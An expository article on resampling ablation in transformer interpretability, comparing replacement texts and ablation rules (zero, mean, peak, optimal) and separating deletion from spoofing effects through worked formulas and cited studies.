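# Resampling ablation with random, shuffled and generated text as a test of neuron importance

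## How neurons are removed by replacing their activations

Resampling ablation tests whether a part of a neural network matters to the network's computation. A researcher runs the network on one text, replaces the values inside that part with the values it had on a different text, and measures how much worse the network's predictions become. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, apply the method to parts of every size, from whole layers to single neurons.

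The replacement activations can come from almost any other text, such as a page from the same collection, a paragraph written by a language model, or a string of random characters. The choice affects the measured damage, sometimes heavily, and researchers have not agreed on a standard.

### Tokens, the residual stream and neurons

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with its token ID, the number that stands for it in the model's vocabulary, a fixed list that typically has tens of thousands of entries. At every position, the language model gives a probability to each possible next token. (Some models, such as RoBERTa, predict hidden tokens instead.) The loss is the average negative log probability that the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. A lower loss is better. For example, a probability of one half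 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.3.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token position, the residual stream, and its layers work by adding to that list. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step for layer *l* at position *t* as

$$z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l$$

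where $z$ is the residual stream, $a$ is the output of the attention layer and $m$ is the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Since the layers only add, an early change to the stream feeds into everything that comes later.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads, and for position *i* a head computes a weighted average over the positions available to it:

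$$y_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the head's input at position *j*, $W_V$ is a learned matrix, and the weights $A_{ij}$ set how much each position contributes. Another learned matrix, the output projection, converts $y_i$ into a vector that is added to the residual stream. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) reports the main experiment on replacement texts, which overwrites individual numbers in $y_i$ just before the output projection. Each of these numbers is called a neuron, and its activation is its value at a given token position in a given input. MLPs also have neurons, but unlike the attention neurons, they pass through an activation function that favours positive values.

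The immediate effect of changing one neuron is easy to see. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, write a head's output as a sum $\sum_k z_k w_k$, where $z_k$ is the activation of neuron *k* and $w_k$ is a fixed column of the output projection. Replacing $z_k$ with $z'_k$ therefore shifts the residual stream by $(z'_k - z_k)\,w_k$. The replacement value sets only the size and sign of this shift, because the weights fix its direction. The effect on later layers is much harder to predict, which is why researchers run the experiment.

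### Why overwriting is a causal intervention

Suppose a neuron takes high values whenever the text is in French. Despite this correlation, the later layers may not use the neuron, or they may get the same information from a dozen other neurons. Measuring the neuron's values on more French text will not distinguish these cases.

Overwriting a neuron's activation can show how the neuron affects the output. In the notation of causal inference, do(*Z* = *z'*) means replacing the rule that normally computes *Z* with a constant and leaving every other rule in the system unchanged. This cuts the links into *Z* but keeps the links out of it. McGrath and colleagues point out that neural networks suit this kind of analysis unusually well, because the researcher knows the whole causal structure, can read every value and can intervene as often as needed. If two runs on the same text differ only in the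 overwriting, then the overwriting caused any difference in the output. That difference is the total effect of the intervention, which includes everything the later layers do in response.

Ahmad and colleagues illustrate why the distinction between observation and intervention matters. They studied four chat models that had to judge factual statements as true or false. From the weights alone, they listed neurons and similar units whose output raises or lowers the scores of words for truth and falsity. When they intervened, one or two neurons in each model accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Some of the other units had no measurable effect, and some pushed against the correct answer. The researchers had first noticed the decisive neurons because their activations differed most between true and false statements, but that observation could only suggest candidates.

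### The procedure and what it leaves open

A resampling experiment on a chosen set of neurons goes like this:

1. Run the intact model on a test text and record the loss.
2. Draw a replacement text, run the intact model on it, and store the activations of the chosen neurons at every position.
3. Run the model on the test text again. Wherever the computation reaches a chosen neuron, overwrite its activation with a stored one, and let the rest of the run continue from there.
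4. Record the loss of this second run on the test text and subtract the loss from step 1.
5. Repeat for many pairs of test text and replacement text, and average the differences.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the same core operation for pairs of similar prompts. In symbols, for a set of neurons *S*, test texts drawn from a distribution *D* and replacement texts drawn from a distribution *R*, the experiment estimates

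$$\Delta(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; x' \sim R}\Big[L\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a_S = a_S(x'))\big) - L(x)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the loss on the test text and $a_S(x')$ stands for the activations of the chosen neurons on the replacement text. The subtraction matters because some texts are simply harder to predict than others. *R* is the replacement distribution, and nothing in the formula says what it should be.

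The same method works with other replacement values. For example, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) replaces the outputs of selected attention heads with average activations just before the output projection. It reports how much this raises the loss on 10,000 web documents, compared with the same model on the same documents without the replacement.

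*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices to make when ablating, including the size of the units, the replacement value and the token positions that receive it. A table in the paper compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made the same set of choices.

Step 3 most naturally means that the activation at the fortieth token of the replacement text replaces the one at the fortieth token of the test text. If the replacement text is too short, the researcher has to pad it or cut the test text. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead pools a head's activations from 96 prompts over all token positions and draws a single one as the replacement. Matching positions is probably less disruptive, since it preserves whatever in an activation depends only on the token's position.

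The first position in a text needs particular care because many models put a special marker there, and its activations can be very different from those elsewhere. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variation in the residual stream lies along its most dominant direction. In the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 97%, but it fell to 3% when they excluded the first position. These figures are for the residual stream, not for neurons inside heads, but they show the risk of moving a value from the first position into the middle of a sentence. A researcher can leave the first position unchanged or exchange it only with another first position. Neither remedy is certain to work in every model, because the share in Qwen-2.5-7B was still 99.7% after the same exclusion.

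The result can also depend on how many replacement texts are drawn. McGrath and colleagues overwrote whole layers with activations from 15 alternative prompts. The ablated layer's own contribution to the model's top answer fell to about zero when averaged over the 15, as it should, but varied widely between individual prompts. An experiment that draws a new replacement for each of many test texts also averages over this variation. If it uses the same replacement for every test text, a different replacement could give a rather different number.

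### Zero, mean, peak and resampling ablation

Ablation means overwriting an activation so that it no longer carries information about the current input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) formalizes this as "total ablation", which covers any of the many rules under which the new value is statistically independent of the current input.

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. It is the simplest rule, though *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value, with no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model.
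- Mean ablation sets the activation to the neuron's average over some dataset.
- Peak ablation, which Pochinkov and colleagues proposed, sets it to the neuron's most common value. They sort the neuron's activations over a dataset into narrow bins and take the midpoint of the fullest bin.
- Resampling ablation sets it to the value that the neuron takes on a different input.

Li and Janson add optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant harms the model least.

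For many neurons, the first three rules give nearly the same replacement value. Pochinkov and colleagues found that most attention neurons have activations spread roughly symmetrically around zero, so their average and peak are both close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy lost under zero and mean ablation of small sets of units. The correlation between the two losses was 0.988 or higher in five model families whose average activations are almost exactly zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages are often well away from zero.

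Resampling differs from the other methods even for a perfectly symmetric neuron, because it inserts a different value each time. Suppose a neuron's activation is almost always near +3 or near −3. Mean ablation would set it to 0 on every text, a value it hardly ever takes. Peak ablation would always use the same one of the two peaks, whereas resampling would insert a value near +3 about half the time and near −3 the other half. McGrath and colleagues explain that mean ablation uses the average activation, while resampling averages the effects of different ablations. The two differ when later layers respond non-linearly.

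Ahmad and colleagues offer a way to compare the rules using two prompts with opposite correct answers. They place a neuron's possible values on a scale where +1 is its activation on the current prompt and −1 is its activation on the opposite one. If the neuron's activation is 3 on the current prompt and 1 on the other, zero ablation puts it at −2, past its activation on the opposite prompt. If the two activations were 1 and −1, zero ablation would put it in the middle of the scale. With resampling, the position depends on the replacement text, so the researcher doesn't choose how far the neuron moves along the scale, and the same ablation may move two neurons by very different amounts.

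### Where resampling came from

The term "resampling ablation" entered interpretability in 2022 with Redwood Research's *causal scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of what a network does. Researchers had swapped activations between inputs before, a practice Miller and colleagues trace back to work on gender bias from 2020. Causal scrubbing swaps activations in ways that should make no difference if the explanation is correct, then checks whether the model still performs. For example, if a head only detects repeated names, its activation on one text with a repeated name should work as well as its activation on any other such text. Resampling ablation is the special case in which the explanation treats a component as irrelevant, so its new activation can come from any input in the dataset.

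The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives three reasons for preferring resampling ablation to zero and mean ablation. The first is that zero and the mean may lie outside the range of plausible activations, as in the +3 and −3 example. The second is that such values can distort measured performance in either direction. Suppose a module is unimportant on the data being tested, but the model gives larger answers when the module's activation is set to its mean. Mean ablation will then make the module look useful on data where the model's answers are already too high, and will seem to improve the model on data where they are too low.

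The third reason concerns variation. The appendix imagines a model with a backup module that takes over whenever a main module is inactive. Zeroing the main module activates the backup, so performance doesn't drop and the main module looks useless. Resampling keeps the main module active with the wrong content, and performance drops. The appendix calls this example somewhat unrealistic, and part of the drop can also be read as an effect of the misleading content rather than the loss of the right content. A reply in the forum discussion *Would you ever really want mean ablation* similarly objects that resampling biases the model toward some particular corrupt output, and holds that the right ablation depends on the question. Consistent with this objection, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, activations from prompts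 built to have a different answer lowered accuracy more than zeros or means did. The paper attributes this to the substituted activations being actively misleading.

When an experiment overwrites many neurons together, the new activations can all come from one replacement text, or each neuron can get its own. The causal scrubbing appendix treats both as reasonable experiments that test slightly different claims. With a single text, the new values are ones that occur together when the model reads that text. With a separate text for each neuron, every value is one that its neuron really takes, but the combination may never occur. The researchers did not sample everything separately because they wanted to keep some of the usual correlations, though they were not sure which ones matter.

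All of this assumed a sensible source of replacement activations. Redwood's researchers drew them from the dataset on which they were trying to explain the model's behaviour. McGrath and colleagues call resampling probably the most principled of the methods because every inserted value is "a naturally-occurring set of activations", and they drew theirs from other factual prompts. That reasoning does not obviously extend to random characters. The neuron does take the stored value on that input, but the model would almost never encounter such an input. Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their procedure differs from the earlier work, where a specific task already supplied a prompt template.

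### Five kinds of replacement text

Resampling ablation cannot remove information that the replacement text shares with the test text. Miller and colleagues observe that it deletes information that varies across the replacement distribution and leaves in place whatever is constant. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing its activations with those from the Italian version of the prompt locates the parts of the model that represent the language. Using activations from "The Louvre is in" instead locates the parts that deal with the landmark, but barely detects those that represent "this is English". Similarly, a neuron that signals English prose may look unimportant if every replacement text is English prose, but important if the replacements are gibberish.

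The candidates below run roughly from least to most like ordinary text. The examples are illustrative.

| Replacement text | Example | Word frequencies | Order and grammar | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | k7 vq;Rz0 pfw)e | lost | lost | none |
| Token IDs drawn uniformly | ographer Lisbon ]); unve 1987 kernel | lost | lost | none |
| Token IDs of a real text, shuffled | island at . The nine leaves the ferry | kept exactly | lost | partly kept, through the choice of words |
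| Model-generated text | The museum opened in 1962 and soon drew large crowds. | roughly kept | mostly kept | usually kept |
| Ordinary text | The ferry leaves the island at nine. | kept | kept | kept |

"Topic" in the table means that the text has a subject at all, which need not be the subject of the test text.

Random characters and uniformly sampled token IDs both produce nonsense, but they give the model different kinds of tokens. The tokenizer splits a random string into very short pieces, often single characters, so the model receives a narrow and unusual selection from its vocabulary. Sampling IDs uniformly skips the tokenizer and makes every token equally likely, so a rare fragment of computer code appears as often as "the", and many of the tokens are whole words.

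Uniform and shuffled IDs are different controls, though an experimenter could describe either as "random tokens". Shuffling keeps every token of a real text, including repetitions, and destroys only the order. The shuffled sentence in the table is still recognizably about a ferry and an island, and a neuron that responds to single words regardless of order may well take its usual values. Drawing IDs uniformly also destroys the token frequencies and the subject. If the two controls gave different losses, the difference could come from either the frequencies or the subject. To separate these causes, a researcher would need another condition, such as IDs drawn independently at their natural frequencies.

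Shuffling an unrelated text makes the new activations independent of the test text, as total ablation requires. If the experimenter shuffles the test text itself, the new activations still carry information about which words it contains, so the ablation is only partial in Li and Janson's sense.

Model-generated text shares most properties of ordinary text, though how many depends on the model and on how the experimenter samples from it. Text from a weak model may drift off topic or repeat itself. Using ordinary text drawn independently from the same collection as the test texts corresponds to resampling ablation as Li and Janson define it. Of the five, this is the closest to how causal scrubbing handles a component that is irrelevant under the explanation being tested.

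Pochinkov and colleagues tried random characters, random tokens and text generated by OPT, one of the models they were testing. They did not try shuffled token IDs or ordinary text. Their paper describes the random-token condition only as "sampling random tokens" and does not give the distribution, so it is unclear whether every token ID was equally likely to be chosen.

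## What the rise in loss measures

Overwriting a neuron's activation removes whatever information it carried about the current text and gives the later layers a new value to process. Either change can raise the loss, and the experiment measures only their combined effect. A large rise could therefore mean that the model relied on the neuron's information, or only that the new value disrupted the later layers.

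### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson base their account of ablation on how well the model could have performed without a given component, which can be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. They measure performance by how close the ablated model's predictions stay to those of the intact model. The researcher may change only the component's value, and the ablation is total because the new value must carry no information about the input. If several replacement rules meet these conditions, the one that does the least damage shows how well the model could have performed.

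Let $M(x)$ be the intact model's prediction on text $x$, and $M(x; a)$ its prediction when the researcher overwrites the component with the value $a$. The ablation loss gap is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(M(X; A'),\, M(X))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(M(X),\, M(X))\big]$$

where $X$ is a random test text and $A'$ is a replacement value statistically independent of $X$. For language models, $\mathcal{L}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The second term is then zero, because it compares the intact model with itself.

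An experimenter can instead score the model on the token that actually comes next, as cross-entropy loss does. This can give a different result from comparing the ablated model with the intact model's predictions. Li and Janson imagine a model that works out a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise, which changes its predictions without making them better or worse on average. The part that adds the noise is important only if the standard is the model's own predictions. When the standard is the correct token, an ablation can even lower the loss. Li and Janson prefer the model's own predictions partly because they include a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which gives more information per text than the single actual next token.

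Deletion is the part of the damage caused by losing the component's information, and spoofing is the part caused by misleading information in the new value. The new value may make the model respond as if it had been given a different text, or it may conflict with the information in the untouched components, so that later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training.

An example from the paper's appendix shows how much more spoofing can raise the loss than deletion. A classifier has two possible inputs with different correct labels, and it depends entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the model lacked that component's information and responded sensibly, it would give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the experimenter inserts the component's value from the other input, the model puts all its probability on the wrong label,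 and the loss is infinite.

The inserted value in this example is one that the component takes naturally, so using natural values does not prevent spoofing. Miller and colleagues report a real case in which Pythia 2.8B had to choose which of three sports a famous player plays. Mean ablation gave 33% accuracy, the same as random guessing. Resampling gave 0%, because the inserted activations pushed the model toward one particular wrong sport. Accuracy below chance is a useful sign of spoofing, since a model that had only lost the information should do no worse than chance.

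In principle, a developer could avoid spoofing by training the model with dropout, which sets random activations to zero. The later layers would learn to handle a zero as a missing value, and zero ablation would then measure deletion fairly accurately. The drawbacks, according to Li and Janson, are that retraining produces a different model from the one under study and that dropout encourages many components to share the same work, which makes the model harder to analyze.

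### Why no replacement does less damage than the best constant

Optimal ablation fixes the component at the constant $a^*$ that gives the lowest average loss on the test texts. Li and Janson prove that no other total ablation method can do less damage:

1. For any constant $a$, let $g(a)$ be the average loss over the test texts when the component is fixed at $a$. By definition, $g$ is smallest at $a^*$.
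2. Take any total ablation rule and look only at the cases where it draws the value $a$. The draw is independent of the test text, so these cases contain the same mixture of test texts as any others. Their average loss is therefore $g(a)$.
3. The average loss over all cases is $\mathbb{E}[g(A')]$, the average of $g$ over the values that the rule draws.
4. An average cannot be lower than the smallest value that goes into it, so $\mathbb{E}[g(A')] \ge g(a^*)$.

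The intact model's loss is the same under every rule, so subtracting it doesn't affect the inequality. The proof doesn't depend on the kind of loss, so it also holds for cross-entropy on the actual next token, provided the replacement is independent of that token too. It therefore applies to random characters, random token IDs and ordinary text, as long as the experimenter draws the replacement text independently of the test text.

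Resampling usually inserts a different value at each token position, so the guarantee holds only if the constant can also differ between positions. A single constant for all positions could in principle do more damage than resampling. Li and Janson used a separate constant for each position when they ablated single components, and one constant for all positions in their experiments on circuits, which are groups of components that together perform a task. No formula gives $a^*$, so they started from the mean and improved it by gradient descent.

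Li and Janson add a second argument to address spoofing, which the proof doesn't cover. Every total ablation removes all the information that the component carried about the input. If resampling raises the loss by 0.5 nats and the best constant raises it by only 0.1, the other 0.4 cannot come from missing information, because both ablations remove the same information. Li and Janson attribute this excess entirely to spoofing, and on one GPT-2 task they found that it made up most of the rise in loss from resampling for the typical component.

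The remaining 0.1 may include effects other than deletion. Li and Janson acknowledge that every available value may give the model some information. If a component normally carries strong and exact information, there may be no value that works as a compromise between the possible inputs.

### Whether importance means the best performance without a component

This argument assumes that a component's importance is the gap between how well the intact model performs and the best it could do without that component. Li and Janson do not claim to have a fully precise definition of importance, and they doubt that anyone can prove that one measure is the correct one. There are good reasons to question the assumption.

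A model may use a component that it could do without. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a small circuit in which a third component becomes active if either of two others is active. Overwriting only one of the two changes nothing, because the other still works. Each therefore has zero importance by Li and Janson's standard, although overwriting both would break the circuit. If the third component needed both of the others, overwriting either one would break the circuit.

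McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters. When they overwrote one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the model's top answer, and late MLPs, which often lower that answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's score. They call the response of the attention layers the Hydra effect, and they warn against concluding that a component is unimportant because ablating it has little effect. They used resampling, so the problem isn't specific to replacing activations with constants.

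Optimal ablation could make the problem worse, since it searches for the value at which the rest of the network performs best. Li and Janson acknowledge that this may activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think a model is unlikely to have many such dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because the redundancy would waste capacity. The Hydra effect is some evidence against this, because it appeared in a model trained without dropout, and nothing obvious in that training would have prepared the model for missing layers.

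*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets a stricter standard, which applies to parts of weight matrices rather than activations. A part counts as fully unimportant on a given input only if the researcher can ablate it by any amount, alone or together with other unimportant parts, without changing the output. Optimal ablation requires only one harmless value. For example, if a neuron's activation is always 3, fixing it at 3 does no damage, so it counts as unimportant under optimal ablation. If the stricter standard were applied to activations, the neuron would be important whenever reducing its activation to 2 or 0 would change the output.

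In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) treat the extra damage from inserted content as evidence about what a component does. They overwrite the output of an attention layer or MLP at the last token of a prompt, once with its output on another prompt and once with zeros. If the output from the other prompt does more damage than zeros, they conclude that the component transports content the task depends on. For example, GPT-2 small correctly completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When they replaced the first MLP's output with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", the correct answer fell from 1st place to 95th. Across a set of factual prompts, swapping this MLP's output had 2.31 times the effect of zeroing it. The MLP ranked first of 24 components by their method but only ninth by zero ablation.

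Much of that extra effect would probably count as spoofing by Li and Janson's account. The two papers address different questions. Spoofing is a problem when measuring how much worse the model would do without a component, but a test of whether the later layers respond to the component's content has to insert some wrong content.

### A neuron with a linear effect

A hypothetical example shows how the damage depends on the replacement text. Suppose a model's output is a single number, $wa + b$, where $a$ is the activation of one neuron, $w$ is a fixed weight and $b$ is the contribution of everything else. Let the damage be the squared change in output. Replacing $a$ with $a'$, the neuron's activation on the replacement text, changes the output by $w(a' - a)$, so the damage is $w^2(a - a')^2$.

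Let the activation have mean $m$ and variance $v$ on the test texts, and mean $m'$ and variance $v'$ on the replacement texts. If the experimenter draws the two texts independently, the average damage is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w^2(a - a')^2\big] = w^2\big(v + v' + (m - m')^2\big)$$

The part $w^2 v$ is the same for every replacement. It is also the damage from replacing the neuron with the best constant, here the mean $m$, so it measures deletion. The rest of the rise in loss is spoofing, which comes from variation among the inserted values ($v'$) and from the difference between their average and the neuron's usual average ($(m - m')^2$). Li and Janson show more generally that the mean is the best constant when the loss is squared error and the output is linear in the component.

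The common replacement rules are special cases of the formula:

| Replacement rule | Mean of new values | Variance of new values | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | $m$ | 0 | $w^2 v$ |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | $w^2(v + m^2)$ |
| Resampling from ordinary text | $m$ | $v$ | $2w^2 v$ |
| Resampling from other text | $m'$ | $v'$ | $w^2(v + v' + (m - m')^2)$ |

In the linear case, resampling a neuron from ordinary text raises the loss exactly twice as much as mean ablation does. Both methods therefore rank the neurons in the same order, and a researcher who only wants the ranking gains nothing by resampling. The factor of two also appears in sensitivity analysis, the statistical study of how a model's output depends on its inputs. Guo and colleagues use a measure from that field that divides the squared change in the output by twice the output's variance, which in the ideal case gives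 a number between 0 and 1.

The formula also fits a result from Miller and colleagues on a GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences with the right name. They kept the circuit intact and replaced the rest of the model's activations with averages over prompts. The circuit scored higher when the averages covered more prompts. They hypothesize that an average over a few prompts still pushes the model toward particular wrong answers. In the linear case, the average of $n$ independent activations has variance $v/n$, so the damage is $w^2 v(1 + 1/n)$. With one prompt this is $2w^2 v$, the same as resampling, and with four it is $1.25w^2 v$. As $n$ grows, it approaches the $w^2 v$ of mean ablation.

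Now let $w = 1$ and compare two neurons. On ordinary text, neuron A has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1, while neuron B is always 3. On two kinds of unusual replacement text, neuron A has a mean of 0 on one and 2 on the other, while neuron B has a mean of 1 on both. Both neurons have a variance of 0.25 on each kind.

| Replacement | Damage for A | Damage for B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0 |
| Zero | 1.25 | 9 |
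| Ordinary text | 2 | 0 |
| Unusual text on which A averages 0 | 1.5 | 4.25 |
| Unusual text on which A averages 2 | 3.5 | 4.25 |

For neuron A, replacement activations from the first kind of unusual text raise the loss less than those from ordinary text, because they vary less and their average is close to the usual one. The second kind raises the loss more than ordinary text does, because it shifts A's average by 1.5. A smaller rise in loss therefore does not show that the replacement text was more natural.

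Neuron B always has the same value on ordinary text, so it carries no information about that text. Mean ablation and resampling from ordinary text therefore give it a damage of 0. With either kind of unusual text the damage is 4.25, more than for A, and all of it is spoofing. The damage still reflects a real dependence, because B contributes a fixed amount to the output and the model would give wrong answers if that amount changed. This matters to someone who wants to know which parts the model needs to produce its output at all, but not to someone who wants to know which parts carry information about the text.

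The weight $w$ has to be the neuron's total effect on the output, including the response of later layers. If later layers made up for 70% of a change, as McGrath and colleagues found for some attention layers, $w$ would fall to 30% of its direct value, and the squared damage to 9%. A neuron with this much compensation could rank far below one with a smaller direct effect and no compensation.

### Groups of neurons

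When an experimenter overwrites several neurons, the damage also depends on how their activations vary together. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Let $w$ now be the list of weights and $m$ and $m'$ the lists of means. Let $C$ and $C'$ be the covariance matrices on test and replacement text, which record how each neuron varies and how each pair varies together. The damage is

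$$w^\top (C + C')\, w + \big(w^\top (m - m')\big)^2$$

If all the new activations come from one replacement text, $C'$ includes the neurons' correlations on that kind of text. If each neuron gets its value from a separate text, the correlations in $C'$ are zero.

For example, take two neurons with weights of 1 and variances of 1, and draw the replacements from ordinary text. Resampling either neuron alone gives a damage of 2. The damage from resampling both depends on their correlation:

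| Correlation between the neurons | Both values from one text | Values from separate texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| −0.9 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

Which procedure produces larger errors depends on the correlation between the two neurons. With a correlation of 0.9, they usually push the output in the same direction, so taking both values from one text produces larger errors. With a correlation of −0.9, they mostly cancel each other, and errors are larger when the values come from separate texts because this removes the cancellation. Each neuron then looks important when ablated alone, but the pair barely matters when both values come from one text.

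The same applies to a single neuron when the experimenter overwrites it at every position, because its activations at different positions may be correlated. The experimenter can preserve those correlations by copying the activations in order from one replacement text instead of drawing a new text for each position.

### Where the formula breaks down

Real transformers are not linear, and a neuron's effect depends on the rest of the text, because later attention layers and normalization steps respond to everything in the residual stream. If this effect varies independently of the neuron's activation and its replacement, the formula still holds with the average of $w^2$ in place of $w^2$. The formula fails if, for example, later layers use the neuron only when its activation is high, and the variance over all texts is then a poor guide to the rise in loss.

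Curvature can reverse the order of the replacement rules. Suppose a simplified version of the earlier neuron has an activation of either +3 or −3, with equal probability, and the model's output is the square of that activation. The intact output is always 9, and resampling also gives 9, so it does no damage. Mean ablation sets the activation to 0, so the output is 0 and the squared error is 81. Using the best constant, +3 or −3, instead of the mean would also do no damage, so Li and Janson's theorem still holds.

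The example also shows that averaging activations, as in mean ablation, gives a different loss from averaging effects, as in resampling. This is true even if the output is linear in the neuron, when both methods give the same average output. For instance, errors of +2 and −2 average to zero, but their squares average to 4.

Like squared error, cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the scores that the model assigns to the tokens. So if those scores depend linearly on the neuron's activation, resampling raises the loss on average at least as much as inserting the mean of the same replacement activations. If the dependence isn't linear, either method can raise the loss more.

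In other respects, cross-entropy differs considerably from squared error. It has no upper limit when the model is confidently wrong, so a few bad replacements can dominate the average. The KL divergence measured against the intact model's predictions is roughly proportional to the squared change in the scores, as long as that change is small. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide for one neuron with a modest effect, but it is much less reliable when an experiment overwrites thousands of neurons together.

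### How the replacement text defines the question

The formula for a single neuron assumes that the replacement text has nothing to do with the test text. If the two texts have something in common that affects the neuron, the new activation will tend to resemble the old one, and the damage becomes

$$w^2\big(v + v' - 2c + (m - m')^2\big)$$

where $c$ is the covariance between the old and new activations. Suppose a neuron averages 4 on French text and 0 on English text, with a further variance of 1 that has nothing to do with language. Half of the test texts are French, and $w = 1$. If the experimenter draws replacements from the same mixture without regard to language, the damage is 10. If each replacement is in the same language as the test text, the damage is only 2, because the language signal survives. With English test texts and French replacements, it is 18. The neuron and the model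 are the same in all three experiments. Only the relation between the two texts differs, and resampling keeps whatever they share.

Guo and colleagues tested the effect of shared content by sorting pairs of factual prompts by whether the two prompts had the same subject, the same relation (such as "is a citizen of") or neither. In GPT-2 small, swapping the first MLP's output had an effect of 0.214 on their scale when both subject and relation differed, 0.172 when the subject was the same and 0.081 when the relation was the same. This MLP's output at the last token therefore seems to carry mostly the relation. In a later attention layer, keeping the subject the same reduced the effect from 0.067 to 0.014, while keeping the relation the same made little difference. A researcher using only pairs with the same subject would have concluded that this attention layer hardly matters.

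A replacement activation can also retain too much information about the test text. Statisticians who study the importance of input features sometimes draw a feature's new value from its distribution given all the other features, so that the combination stays plausible. Li and Janson point out that a neuron's value can usually be predicted almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer. Drawing it this way would therefore return nearly the original activation, and the loss would barely rise even if the neuron were vital.

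Miller and colleagues describe a test that gave misleading results because it mixed two kinds of ablation. Earlier work had tested three circuit-finding methods on tiny transformers built to carry out a known program. It defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, but the search methods used resampling. Some of the information that the program needs is the same on every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, while resampling leaves it in place, so the search methods could leave out the connections that carry it. Two of the methods also ablated whole components, although the correct circuit was defined as a set of connections. When Miller and colleagues corrected both mismatches, all three methods found the correct circuit perfectly.

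The problem also occurs with image classifiers. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) examines explanations that mark the pixels that supposedly determined a medical image classifier's result. One way to check such an explanation is to replace the marked pixels and see how much the classifier's performance drops. The paper tried several replacements, including the average over the image and the average over healthy samples, and the outcome depended on the choice. A reference explanation built to do well on the test did not do so consistently. The paper concludes that, in its setting, ablation tests do not meaningfully measure the quality of explanations.

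Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation determines the task", so it makes no sense to ask for the best circuit for a set of prompts without saying how to isolate it. They recommend zero ablation to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation to find the mechanism that picks the right name once the model is going to output one. They say it is often unclear whether mean ablation or resampling is better for a particular experiment.

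A commenter on their post wrote that there is a correct kind of ablation if the researcher asks the question clearly enough. Zero ablation would suit the question of how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. Mean ablation and resampling would both approximate, with little compute, the model's average behaviour over all possible replacements. A deliberately harmful replacement would suit questions about the worst case. One of the post's authors agreed and said they had been trying to make the same point.

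The author still disagreed that resampling takes more compute than mean ablation, and thought mean ablation was useful in its own right because resampling biases the model toward a particular wrong output. The commenter had in mind a version of resampling that averages over all the replacements, which does take more compute. Averaging would remove the bias toward any single wrong output, but the linear case shows that the extra loss would remain if the experimenter averaged the losses rather than the outputs.

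Another commenter objected that the term "mean ablation" is incomplete unless the researcher names the dataset. The commenter's example was that a mean over general web text should work about as well as zero ablation for finding the mechanism that makes the model output a name. The author conceded that the post's wording was imprecise. The linear formula supports the objection, because a mean from a different dataset adds $(m - m')^2$ to the damage. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* specifies that its means come from altered versions of the task's own prompts.

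The commenter's approach of starting from the question is harder to apply to random characters. Resampling from random characters measures the effect of giving a neuron the values it has on gibberish while the rest of the network processes ordinary text. Some of the rise in loss comes from losing information about the particular text, as with any independent replacement. But the rise also reflects any difference between the neuron's average on gibberish and its average on ordinary text, even if the neuron never varies on ordinary text.

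## A direct comparison of three replacement texts

Pochinkov and colleagues appear to have run the only published experiment that compares several kinds of replacement text in the same models. They presented it in July 2024, in a short late-breaking paper at a conference on explainable AI. Their main purpose was to propose peak ablation, and they describe the replacement texts in a single sentence. The three texts gave very different losses, and none was consistently the least harmful.

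### Models, data and procedure

Three of the four models process text. OPT 1.3B, from Meta, and Mistral 7B, from Mistral AI, have 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters and predict the next token. RoBERTa Large predicts tokens that the experimenter has hidden. The fourth model, ViT Base, is a vision transformer. It cuts a picture into square patches, handles them much as a language model handles tokens, and assigns the picture to one of 1,000 classes.

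The test text came from the Pile, a large mixed collection of writing and computer code, and the pictures came from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Every condition used the same sample of 100,000 tokens or 1,000 images. Sampling error should change a language model's accuracy by only a fraction of a percentage point, but it could change the vision transformer's by one or two points because the image sample is much smaller.

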